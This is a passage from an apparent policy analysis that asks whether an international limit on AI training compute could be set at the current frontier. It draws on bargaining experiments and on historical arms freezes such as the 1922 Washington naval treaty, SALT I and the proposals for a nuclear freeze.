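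When there were two £5 discs, almost every pair of players took one each. When the discs were worth £6 and £5, 151 of the 156 pairs still took one each. In 100 of those pairs, both players took the disc nearer to them, and in the other 51 both took the one further away. Position influenced who got the extra pound, even though it had no bearing on the rules. When the discs were worth £8 and £3, about a quarter of pairs ended with nothing, and position no longer clearly affected who got the £8.

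Equality mattered more than the discs' positions. In one game, the discs nearest to one player were worth £3 in total and those nearest to the other were worth £8, but the players could also divide them into £5 and £6. Of the 72 pairs, 68 settled on £5 and £6, and none settled on £3 and £8. However, players rarely gave up money to make the division exactly equal. When there were three £5 discs, only about one pair in ten left one unclaimed so that both would get £5.

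Pairs also agreed about as often when the discs' positions gave no cue as when they did. So a conspicuous level such as the frontier might influence the terms of a treaty without rescuing talks that would otherwise have failed.

### Equal in what?

A common ceiling seems equal because the same number applies to everyone. But the parties can measure equality in more than one way, as Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan showed in 1982. In their experiment, two players had twelve minutes to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a one per cent chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes were different. Suppose one could win $20 and the other $5. If they split the tickets equally, they have the same chance of winning, but the first can expect $10 on average and the second only $2.50. If the first takes 20 tickets and the second takes 80, each can expect $4.

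Both players always knew their own prize, and Roth and Murnighan varied whether they knew the other's. When the player with the smaller prize did not know the other's, agreements tended towards 50 tickets each, according to a review by Isoni and colleagues. When that player did know, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings, because the player could now ask for a second division that also looked fair. When both players knew everything, about one pair in six failed to agree.

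Negotiators might likewise start with the same FLOP limit for every country. If analysts then published estimates of what each country would gain from that limit, a country that stood to gain less could ask for equal benefits instead, which would require different limits or compensation.

Unequal holdings can also make people less likely to settle on an equal split. In a 1992 experiment by Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, two players could share £10 if they had all four aces between them. When each held two, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one player held three and the other held one, only about half in each position demanded £5. A third of those with one ace asked for just £2.50, their proportional share, but only 12 per cent of those with three asked for the proportional £7.50, and twice as many asked for £6. Similarly, a country with a large lead in training compute may win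 some concession for it without persuading others to accept an own-level freeze.

Uniqueness may not be enough to make an option a focal point. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* discusses games in which players had to choose the same one of three divisions. When the divisions were 10–9, 9–10 and 9–9, 69 per cent chose 9–9. When the third division was 9–8 instead, it was still the odd one out, but only 5.6 per cent chose it. The largest training run so far is unique in a similar sense, but these games suggest it would attract more support as a ceiling if both sides also saw it as fair.

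### Other reasons to favour what exists

A focal point works through each party's expectations about the other, but people often favour existing arrangements even when they decide alone. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated this in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988) with hypothetical choices, such as how to invest an inheritance. Respondents were more likely to choose an investment when told that much of the money was already in it than when they saw the same options in a neutral list. Xiao, Lam, Piara and Feldman repeated four of the scenarios with more than 600 Americans in 2021 and found the bias in three.

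Status-quo bias could make officials prefer a freeze regardless of what they expected the other government to accept. It could equally make them prefer no treaty, depending on whether they see the status quo as the current size of models or as the freedom to train larger ones. Once a treaty was in force, the same bias would help to preserve its ceiling, even one far from the frontier at the time.

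Loss aversion is the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler tested it in 1990 by giving some students a mug and asking how much money they would take for it. The median answer was about $7. Other students, who had no mug, were offered a choice between a mug and money, and typically chose the money once it exceeded about $3. Both groups would leave with a mug or with cash, but only the first group felt they were giving up a mug. The effect depends on experience. In 2003, John List found that seasoned traders of sports memorabilia showed little of it.

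Loss aversion can also change behaviour in coordination games. Parravano and Poulsen cite several experiments in which people played quite differently when they could lose money. Loss aversion predicts that a leading country that measured losses from its largest existing run would fight harder against a ceiling ten times lower than for one ten times higher. The size of that run could then become a sticking point even if neither side had thought it conspicuous. If the country instead measured losses from the run it had planned for next year, it would start resisting at that higher level.

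Anchoring is the tendency of a number to pull later judgements towards it. In *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler had people act out negotiations, including one over the sale of a pharmaceutical plant. The side that made the first offer tended to get the better price, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other side concentrated on its own target, or on what its opponent would do if the talks failed.

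An anchor doesn't have to be an existing level, or even a sensible one. If the first draft proposed 10²⁴ FLOP, anchoring would pull the ceiling down towards 10²⁴. It would favour the current frontier level only if someone proposed that level first. Anchoring should also produce a ceiling near the first number proposed, whereas parties using a focal point should settle exactly on it.

An opening proposal may both help the parties coordinate and favour whoever makes it. Russell Cooper and colleagues studied a game in 1993 in which one outcome gave the first player 600 points and the second player 200, and the other outcome reversed these. Without communication, pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome 19 per cent of the time. When the first player could send a non-binding message stating their intended move, the figure rose to 96 per cent. The message gave both players the same expectation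 of what would happen. A government that proposed a ceiling at the frontier early and publicly might gain a similar advantage, though its rival could make a counterproposal, which the second player in this game could not.

### From students to governments

The experimenters deliberately used cues that carried no information about who would gain, but the compute frontier does carry it. Negotiators would be reacting to the frontier's consequences as well as its prominence, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of its appeal would come from prominence alone.

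Governments would have far more at stake than the £18 top prize in Parravano and Poulsen's games, but the results give no reason to think that higher stakes would make rivals more willing to follow a conspicuous cue. Governments also decide in groups, and the evidence on that is slightly more encouraging. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng found in 2019 that teams of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were not very different. However, two students sharing a prize have the same interests, while a delegation may include a defence ministry and a trade ministry that want different treaties.

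Culture may also matter. In a 2014 experiment by Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing, Indian participants were more likely than Americans to go along with an unequal outcome when it was made conspicuous. Americans responded more strongly when the equal outcome was conspicuous. American and Chinese officials might likewise disagree about which ceiling is the obvious one.

Talks between governments last for months, and diplomats can often extend them. In the 90-second negotiations, agreements came quickly in the first half-minute and again just before the deadline. Schelling's argument that cues still matter when the parties can talk depends on such a deadline, because at the last moment there is no time left to talk and each side must guess what the other will do. Diplomats can also offer compensation, which the students could not. A pair bargaining over discs worth £8 and £3 had no way to agree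 that whoever got the £8 would later hand some of it over. A government could accept a less favourable ceiling in return for access to chips or stricter inspections. This would reduce the conflict of interest, and the experiments suggest that a conspicuous level would then have more influence.

In these experiments, a deal was final once both students accepted it, and no outsider had to approve it. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Senators would not have sat through the talks, and might find "no larger than the largest model so far" easier to accept than a number reached through months of bargaining.

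In nearly all of the games, both players also got nothing if they failed to agree, whereas a government might prefer an unlimited race to some of the proposed ceilings. The experimenters have connected their games to superpower rivalry only by analogy. Sugden suggested to the American Economic Association that the United States and the Soviet Union each tacitly conceded the other's sphere of influence, much as players on the grid left each other the nearest discs. In his account, this was why the United States held back when Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956 and why the Soviet Union retreated over Cuba in 1962. Failure to coordinate in either crisis could have led to nuclear war.

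## When have states agreed to stop at existing levels?

Rival great powers have twice used existing forces as the basis for limiting their most important weapons, at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 and in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ended in 1972. Both times, the negotiators had to argue about which weapons already existed and made concessions elsewhere to secure the numbers, even though the agreements are known as freezes.

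### Hughes's proposal

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning bigger battleships and battlecruisers, known as capital ships, which were the most heavily armed ships of the time. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that all three countries stop at once and build no more capital ships for at least ten years. Hughes argued that one building programme inevitably leads to another, so rules that merely regulated the competition would fail (Harding and Hughes, 1921).

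Hughes also proposed basing how much each navy could keep on its existing strength, "including the extent of construction already effected" on unfinished ships. The United States would scrap 15 new ships, on which it had spent more than $330 million, and 15 old ones. Britain would give up four planned battlecruisers and 19 older ships, and Japan seven new ships and ten old ones. The Spectator (1921) reported that this would leave Britain with 22 capital ships, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. After the ten years, each country could replace its ageing ships, up to 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan.

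Existing strength thus determined each country's share, but the totals were far below what the three navies had. The shares set the treaty's 5:5:3 ratio, which EBSCO, a reference publisher, describes as approximately matching existing strength. How closely it matched depended on what one counted, as the tonnages in Hughes's plan show.

| Capital ships counted | United States | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
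|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships, if *Mutsu* was unfinished | 728,000 tons | 460,000 tons | 63% |
| Finished ships, if *Mutsu* was finished | 728,000 tons | 493,000 tons | 68% |
| Finished ships and all new ones at full size | 1,346,000 tons | 749,000 tons | 56% |

Negotiators could have defended any of these percentages as the existing ratio. Hughes's 60 per cent lies among them and has the advantage of being a round number. Britain's share depended even more on which ships were counted. Hughes proposed that Britain and the United States be equal. Britain's finished ships came to about a million tons, over a third more than America's, but the United States would have moved ahead if both countries had completed their new ships.

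### The battleship *Mutsu*

Japan wanted a ratio of 10:10:7. Its naval planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. At 70 per cent, Japan would face an American fleet 1.43 times the size of its own, and at 60 per cent the American fleet would be 1.67 times as large. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, told Hughes and the British delegate Arthur Balfour in early December that experts in Tokyo had worked out the 70 per cent ratio some time before, and that Japan's government and parliament supported it. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936, quotes the minutes.

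The dispute came to centre on the Japanese ship *Mutsu*. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Hughes would have let each country keep one recently completed giant, the British *Hood*, the American *Maryland* and the Japanese *Nagato*. He listed *Mutsu*, *Nagato*'s sister ship, for scrapping on the grounds that Japan had launched but not finished her. Kato objected that *Mutsu* had been practically complete for months, had steamed 500 miles under her own power and had entered commission two days earlier. That would put her commissioning after Hughes's speech, but naval reference works usually date it to 24 October, before the conference opened.

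The delegates disagreed about when a ship becomes part of existing strength. Inspection would not have settled this for *Mutsu*, since a battleship of 33,800 tons could not be hidden and nobody disputed that she was afloat. The delegates also had to consider public opinion. A report from Tokyo on 29 November, in the collection of the National Library of New Zealand, describes a "desperate press campaign" against losing her. Kato told Hughes that he did not know how to justify scrapping her to his own people.

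In mid-December Hughes and Balfour let Japan keep *Mutsu*. Balfour insisted that the ratio stay the same and that Japan scrap older tonnage to compensate, according to a contemporary press report in the newspaper archive Papers Past. Japan gave up the older battleship *Settsu*. The United States could finish two *West Virginia*-class battleships and would then scrap two old ones. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each and would then scrap four. Keeping *Mutsu* therefore added five modern battleships to Hughes's plan, and the agreement on existing strength came to include two ships that Britain had not begun building.

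The maximum for replacement ships rose as well, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons for Britain and the United States and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan. That is five per cent for each country, which kept the ratio at exactly 5:5:3. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) gives these tonnages:

| Country | Capital ships kept at first | Tonnage kept at first | Maximum for replacements |
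|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 |
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 |

The British fleet would stay larger than the American fleet for years. Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, told his government in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922) that he expected the two fleets to reach 15 ships each only in 1942. France and Italy did not have to destroy anything immediately. The negotiators had agreed on a future ratio and let each navy approach it gradually from its own starting point.

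### What Japan received for accepting 60 per cent

Kato asked Hughes and Balfour to help him find an argument that would persuade the Japanese public to accept the lower ratio. He suggested that it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen its defences and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, because news of American fortifications in the Pacific always caused alarm in Japan. Japan would do the same on several of its own islands.

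Hughes replied that Americans would probably refuse to limit their right to fortify their own possessions. He suggested a weaker arrangement in which either country could fortify its islands after giving notice, but the other could then leave the naval treaty. He later accepted Kato's idea on condition that Japan agreed to the rest of the American plan and to a wider pact on the Pacific. Under Article XIX, the three powers agreed to maintain "the status quo at the time of the signing" on specified Pacific islands. They could repair what they had there but could not add bases, coastal defences or facilities for servicing warships. The article covered Guam and the Philippines but exempted Hawaii.

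This was the simplest kind of freeze at each state's own level, and nobody needed to express the limit as a number. The freeze may have been worth more to Japan than another ten percentage points of tonnage, because a fleet far from its dockyards cannot fight at full strength for long. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the bargain gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

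It is less clear how much the United States gave up. In the meeting that Pell recorded in 1936, Admiral William Standley pointed out that the country had held the Philippines for 38 years and never fortified them. But an official who had searched the conference minutes concluded that Washington had agreed to the clause largely as a concession to Japan. A state gives up little by promising not to do something it was unlikely to do anyway, but the promise can still be valuable to a rival that was worried about it.

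The treaty also let each country convert two of the unfinished ships it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, so that some of the money already spent on them was not wasted.

### Reading the other side's instructions

Shortly before the conference, Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau, which the State Department and the army jointly funded, broke Japan's diplomatic code. According to the U.S. Army, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. It learned the lowest ratio that Tokyo would accept, which gave the American delegation an advantage that Kato did not know about. Yardley made the story public in *The American Black Chamber* (Yardley, 1931).

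In the most important telegram, sent on 28 November, Tokyo instructed Kato to try for a ratio of 10 to 6.5. If he had to accept 10 to 6, he was to secure a guarantee that the Pacific defences would at least stay as they were. Hughes could therefore hold out for 10 to 6 without much fear that Japan would walk away. The final treaty gave Japan almost exactly these fallback terms.

The ratio's prominence may have shaped Japan's position before espionage revealed that position to the Americans. Tokyo sent the telegram more than two weeks after Hughes had announced his figures in public. Japan's experts had settled on 70 before the conference. Their government's minimum may have moved to 60 because Hughes had proposed 60, and because the Americans had presented it as a description of existing fleets rather than as a demand. The decoded messages show what Japan was prepared to accept by late November,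 but not what it would have accepted if Hughes had opened with 50 or 65.

### The limit on a single ship

The ratio applied to whole fleets. A compute ceiling applies to single models, so Article V is a closer counterpart. It limited every new capital ship in all five navies to 35,000 tons.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons, a round number slightly above the newest American and Japanese battleships, which displaced between 32,000 and 34,000 tons. The limit was well below the ships that the American, British and Japanese navies had planned. It was also below the largest existing warship, *Hood*, which displaced 41,200 tons and which Britain kept. The limit on guns, by contrast, was 16 inches, the calibre that *Maryland* and *Nagato* already carried.

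The tonnage limit is only a partial precedent for a ceiling at the level of the largest training run. The delegates set the limit near the size of the largest existing ships, rounded it, and made an exception for the one ship above it. A treaty on AI could similarly let a developer keep an exceptionally large model while prohibiting anyone from training another of that size. The country with that model would then have a lasting advantage, whereas Britain's advantage was temporary because battleships wear out.

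### Freezing missile launchers in 1972

Half a century later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a more literal freeze in the SALT I Interim Agreement, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Its first article barred both countries from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July. In an accompanying statement, they agreed that launchers under "active construction" on the day of signature could be completed. They also agreed to observe the limits from that day, so neither could rush to start new silos before July.

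The 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement contains no figure for ICBM launchers. The United States had 1,054 and was building no more. American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including those under construction. Soviet negotiators did not have to confirm the estimate, because each country only had to stop starting new silos, and satellites could detect new construction.

Missile submarines were harder to count, because Soviet shipyards did much of the assembly under cover. Article III limits submarines and their launchers to those "operational and under construction" on the date of signature, but allows replacements for older missiles. A protocol gives the figures.

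| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, finished or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers treated as existing | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed, after replacements | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The replacement rule let each country exchange older launchers for new ones on submarines. The Soviet Union had to dismantle 210 older launchers to go from 740 submarine launchers to 950. The United States could go from 656 to 710 by retiring its 54 Titan missiles. Neither country's total would rise, but each could shift weapons from land to sea, where an enemy would find them harder to destroy. Calling this a freeze is misleading for submarines, since the Soviet missile submarine fleet could keep growing for years.

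The submarine limits came out of a rather untidy negotiation. In early 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, indicated to the Soviet ambassador that Washington could accept a freeze with or without submarines. American military leaders wanted submarines included. When Kissinger went secretly to Moscow in April 1972, Brezhnev gave him a paper with limits of 950 launchers and 62 submarines, and the final protocol adopted those limits.

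The two governments still had to agree on how many launchers the Soviet Union already had. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet navy had 41 to 43 modern missile submarines, finished or being built, while the Soviet side claimed 48. The Soviet Union had an incentive to overstate its forces, because it could have every launcher that counted as existing without dismantling an old one. Forty-eight submarines with 16 launchers each would have made 768, and Moscow would then have needed to give up only 182 old launchers to reach 950. After bargaining over the number, the two governments settled on 740 at the summit itself.

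The same incentive could appear in talks on compute. If a common ceiling were set at the largest existing run, a country that wanted room to grow would have reason to exaggerate its largest run, or to insist that one still in progress counted at its planned size. As with *Mutsu*, negotiators would have to decide whether something unfinished counted as existing, and a developer can lengthen a training run more easily than a shipyard can enlarge a battleship.

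### Why Washington accepted the smaller number

The agreement left the Soviet Union with about 650 more missile launchers than the United States, an inequality that many senators disliked. Nixon's government accepted it mainly because it had no missile-building programme to give up. The United States had stopped adding ICBM silos and missile submarines in 1967, and its next class of submarine, Trident, would not be ready until after the agreement expired. The Soviet Union was building about eight missile submarines a year, so the gap would have widened if the talks had failed. Kissinger told members of Congress in June 1972 to judge the freeze by the situation it prevented rather than the one it preserved.

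The United States was also ahead in much of what the agreement left out. It had roughly 450 long-range bombers to the Soviet Union's 150, as well as aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. It was fitting its missiles with multiple warheads, which the limit on launchers did not restrict. Two of its allies, Britain and France, had missile submarines of their own. Soviet negotiators declared that their country would add submarines if America's allies did, and the American delegation rejected the claim.

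The Soviet Union also got limits on missile defences, in a separate Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day. Moscow had wanted these limits more than limits on offensive weapons, and Washington would accept them only if offensive weapons were limited too.

The Interim Agreement's short term made its unequal totals easier to accept. It was to last five years unless the two countries replaced it sooner, so neither was agreeing to the other's numbers permanently. They had not finished a successor when it expired in October 1977, and both said they would keep observing it while they negotiated. The Washington treaty, in contrast, ran until at least the end of 1936. A short term might also make a compute ceiling easier to sign. But five years is a long time in AI, because at the historical rate the largest training run would grow almost two-thousandfold.

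### Did the existing level make the difference?

In both cases the parties' interests alone could have led them to much the same result, even if no number had stood out. Erik Goldstein's chapter in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) describes how Britain came out of the war with a weakened economy and troubles across its empire. Britain could hardly afford a new naval race, and moderate politicians in Japan also feared the cost. Kato saw that mutual limits would shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. In 1972 the United States stood to gain from almost any limit that stopped Soviet construction.

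These interests explain why the governments wanted to stop, but limits at a range of levels could have served them. In the SALT talks, the existing level seems to have helped narrow that range. In August 1970 the American delegation proposed an equal limit of 1,900 missile launchers and bombers, including no more than 1,710 missile launchers. The second figure was the existing American total, so the proposal would have set a common ceiling at one side's own level. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it wanted to count the American aircraft in Europe. A freeze on launchers allowed the negotiators to set aside that dispute and agree to stop building without deciding what a fair balance would be or how many bombers were worth one missile.

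The best evidence from the Washington conference comes from aircraft carriers. Hughes proposed limits of 80,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 48,000 for Japan. The final treaty raised these limits by more than two-thirds, to 135,000 and 81,000, but kept the 5:3 ratio. That ratio could not have come from existing carrier strength, because the three navies had very few carriers and the treaty treated all of them as experimental. The delegates had applied a rule for battleships to a new kind of ship. This is consistent with Troitskiy's view that negotiators settle on a principle first and then choose numbers to fit it.

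The principle did not succeed for every type of ship. Hughes offered the same ratio for submarines, and for cruisers and destroyers together, but the conference agreed on no total for any of them. Salmond explains that Britain wanted to abolish submarines and, when the others refused, would not accept limits on the number of ships it might need to hunt them. The ratio was as conspicuous for these ships as for battleships, but a country that felt its supply lines were at stake could ignore it.

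In a foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, the historian Ernest May recalls that military and naval officers criticised the Washington treaties from the start, because they thought a country should match its forces to the threats it faced rather than to existing levels. Hughes's proposal surprised the admirals at the conference, and its immediate popularity left them powerless. In later naval talks officers had more say, and progress was slower. This suggests that an existing level appeals more when politicians and the public decide quickly than when specialists have time to work out what they need.

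Both agreements also had advantages that an AI agreement may lack. Battleships and silos took years to build, and rivals could count them from outside. America's missile programme had already paused by 1972, and in 1921 all three naval powers had financial reasons to want a pause. A government that asked AI developers to stop at the present level would interrupt a programme at full speed. That is closer to what Moscow accepted in 1972 than to what Washington did, although Moscow could finish everything it had begun.

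Washington and SALT I are also a selected sample. Both are famous because the negotiators succeeded, and a search for treaties based on existing levels will miss the proposals that a rival refused. To judge how much an existing level helps, one would also have to look at cases where governments proposed a freeze and failed to get it.

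## Why were other freeze proposals refused or replaced?

From 1964, governments and campaigners repeatedly proposed that the nuclear powers freeze their forces at existing levels. Most of these proposals failed. SALT I did achieve a freeze, but a different rule replaced it within three years. Governments that objected usually cited inequality or inspection, and nearly all of them also had weapons on the way that a freeze would have stopped.

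### Johnson's offer of 1964

On 21 January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore "freezing the numbers and kinds of their strategic nuclear vehicles". His proposal, in *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (Johnson, 1964), covered bombers and missiles, and both offensive and defensive weapons.

According to a declassified history of the Johnson years by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the agency first wanted to propose a 30 per cent cut in nuclear missiles and bombers, but other departments would not agree. The freeze offer came out of that argument. Existing levels were thus the easiest position for the U.S. government to agree on internally.

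Existing levels favored the United States. Between 1961 and the end of 1964, the American intercontinental missile force grew from about 60 to more than 800, while the Soviet Union had about 200. The United States was also well ahead in long-range bombers. Johnson was offering to freeze each side at its own level, which would have preserved an American lead of about four to one in intercontinental missiles.

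American officials also expected one of their own projects to escape the freeze: the multilateral force, a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews. According to the agency's history, officials thought a treaty would take three or four years to negotiate, and the fleet might well exist by then.

Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate in Geneva, attacked the plan in March. *Soviet Attack On Missile Freeze Plan* (1964), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reports that he called it an excuse to build up medium-range and tactical weapons, which the freeze did not cover. He also complained that it would leave enormous stockpiles untouched and would not affect the Polaris missiles Britain was getting from the United States.

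Inspection was the other obstacle. In August the American delegation explained how it wanted to verify the freeze. Its plan did not require checking how many weapons each side already had, a demand that had blocked earlier talks, but Soviet delegates still thought it involved too many inspectors. That March, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had summed up his country's traditional policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. He was talking about closed nuclear plants, but a freeze destroys no weapons, so under the same policy it could not justify any inspection.

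Washington had not worked out what its inspectors would do, either. The State Department's *Summary of Actions*, from a meeting about a June 1964 paper on verification, lists four questions that officials had yet to settle: how to control launchers, how far to restrict research and prototype tests, which missile defences to include, and whether spot inspections would need aerial surveillance.

Some of the Soviet Union's allies rejected the idea of preserving a balance. In a September debate on general disarmament, Czechoslovakia's delegate, Klusák, argued that the existing situation gave no state any security and that the concept of a military balance had helped to wreck every earlier attempt at disarmament (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting*, 1964). A British minister had told Parliament in July that there had been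 no progress because "the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard, 1964).

It is hard to tell whether inspection or American superiority was the bigger obstacle for the Soviet Union. Tsarapkin hinted privately that something might be possible if the Americans dropped their inspection demands, but he never made a counter-offer. The agency concluded that Moscow would not accept measures that preserved American superiority. The Soviet Union did accept a freeze eight years later, but by then it had more missile launchers than the United States and satellites had replaced inspectors. Since both obstacles were gone, the later freeze doesn't show which one had been decisive.

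American generals agreed with the Soviets that an early halt would favour the United States. Johnson had also proposed to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, at a time when Soviet stocks were much smaller than American ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the gap would narrow after 1965 and that a halt might then no longer favour the United States.

### From unequal totals to an equal ceiling

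Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, was one of the senators who disliked SALT I's unequal totals, and he thought no lasting treaty should contain such a gap. Congress approved the agreement in September 1972 but attached an amendment by Jackson asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to fewer intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Nixon's administration came to support the amendment, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*.

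The argument was partly about which date to use for comparison. A critique in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) objects that the agreement's defenders compared it only with the forces expected after five years without a deal, and deliberately ignored the forces that existed when the talks began. In late 1969 the two countries had roughly equal numbers of land-based missiles in service. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the American number then stayed the same while the Soviet number rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500. If the negotiators had used the opening day of the talks as their cut-off date, Jackson would have had much less reason to object.

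Equal numbers became a principal American aim in the next round of talks, as *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* explains. In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok and agreed that each country could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, and that up to 1,320 of its missiles could carry multiple warheads. The 1972 freeze had set no limit on heavy bombers, as Ford points out in a memoir excerpt in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control*.

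The table compares those ceilings with the forces in 1972 and with the figures the two governments declared when they signed the SALT II treaty in 1979.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers under the 1972 freeze | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| The same, plus long-range bombers | about 2,160 | about 2,510 |
| Launchers and bombers declared in 1979 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| **Ceiling agreed in 1974** | **2,400** | **2,400** |
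| Multiple-warhead missiles declared in 1979 | 1,046 | 752 |
| **Ceiling agreed in 1974** | **1,320** | **1,320** |

Neither ceiling was set at an existing level. The overall limit was a round number between the two countries' totals, and by 1979 it was within seven of the midpoint, which may be a coincidence. This limit would have made the Soviet Union retire about a hundred launchers or bombers and let the United States add about as many. The limit on multiple-warhead missiles was higher than the number either side had even five years later.

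Equal ceilings therefore required little sacrifice from either country. *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* notes that the ceilings were high enough for both to deploy most of the weapons they were planning. It adds that the Soviet Union had stopped asking for compensation for American aircraft based near its borders and for British and French missile submarines. The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* on the Vladivostok terms still refers to a ban on building new land-based launchers, which was part of the old freeze.

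SALT II kept the limit of 2,400 and would have lowered it to 2,250 from 1981, according to the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Critics in *The United States and SALT* (1979), a film made for the ratification debate, argue that the treaty only appears equal and fails Jackson's test. The Soviet Union could keep 308 very large missiles of a type the United States did not have. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because President Carter asked it to postpone the debate after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

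An own-level freeze on compute might have a similar history. The country that was behind could tolerate it for a few years, but its legislators would probably insist on equal limits in any permanent agreement. The leading country would then want those limits set high enough to allow its own plans.

### Missiles in Europe: a freeze, the past or zero

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to station 572 American missiles there from 1983, unless negotiations made them unnecessary.

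In February 1981 Brezhnev proposed that both sides stop deploying new medium-range missiles in Europe. A year later he announced that the Soviet Union had stopped doing so west of the Urals. By then it had about 300 SS-20s, most of them within range of Europe. None of the 572 American missiles planned for Europe had arrived, so a freeze would have made the Soviet lead permanent.

NATO governments therefore used the levels from before the first SS-20 as their baseline. In their view, Brezhnev was asking them to accept a build-up he had just finished. The two sides also disagreed about what the existing levels were. Soviet officials replied that the sides were already equal, at about a thousand weapons each, because they counted American aircraft in Europe and British and French missiles.

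President Reagan's proposal of November 1981 was simpler than either position. The United States would cancel its 572 missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and all its older medium-range missiles. This went further than restoring the status quo ante, since some of the older missiles had been in place for about twenty years. Many people at the time thought Reagan had chosen zero because Moscow was sure to refuse it.

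Moscow refused. In the summer of 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe, but both governments rejected it. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The two countries did not sign a treaty until December 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

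The two sides eventually agreed on zero, but only after six years, a change of Soviet leader and the arrival of American missiles that Washington could offer to remove. Zero also had a practical advantage over every other number, because an inspector who found a single missile had found a violation. Brezhnev's freeze had failed mainly because of its timing. If he had offered it in 1976, before the SS-20 entered service, NATO would have had much less reason to object. Similarly, if a government completed an unusually large training run and then proposed a freeze at that level, its rivals would probably ask for the previous year's level instead.

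### The Nuclear Freeze campaign

The U.S. Senate had already sought a general freeze in 1970. With the SALT talks under way, it called on the president to propose an immediate halt to the further development of all strategic nuclear weapons. In a chapter on the subject, the National Academies describe SALT I and SALT II as partial freezes and say that mass support for a complete freeze began in 1980.

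In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, circulated a short document titled *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. She wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. She argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal and that either country could already destroy the other several times over, so neither would lose by stopping. She worried more about the next generation of missiles than the existing one, because the new missiles would be accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, which would tempt both governments to fire first in a crisis. She also thought a complete halt would be easier to verify than a detailed treaty, because inspectors would not have to distinguish permitted production from forbidden production.

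The idea of a freeze spread quickly. In June 1982 roughly a million people demonstrated in New York. In August the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202, and that autumn voters supported the freeze in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on it. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, after opponents had added qualifications. The Senate set the proposal aside that October by 58 votes to 40.

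Reagan claimed that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. In March 1982 he told reporters that the Soviet Union had a definite margin of superiority. A year later he argued that a freeze would reward the Soviet build-up, prevent the United States from modernising its ageing weapons and leave Moscow with no reason to accept cuts. He added that an honest freeze would need long negotiations over what to limit and how to check it. The American experience of 1964 supports that last point.

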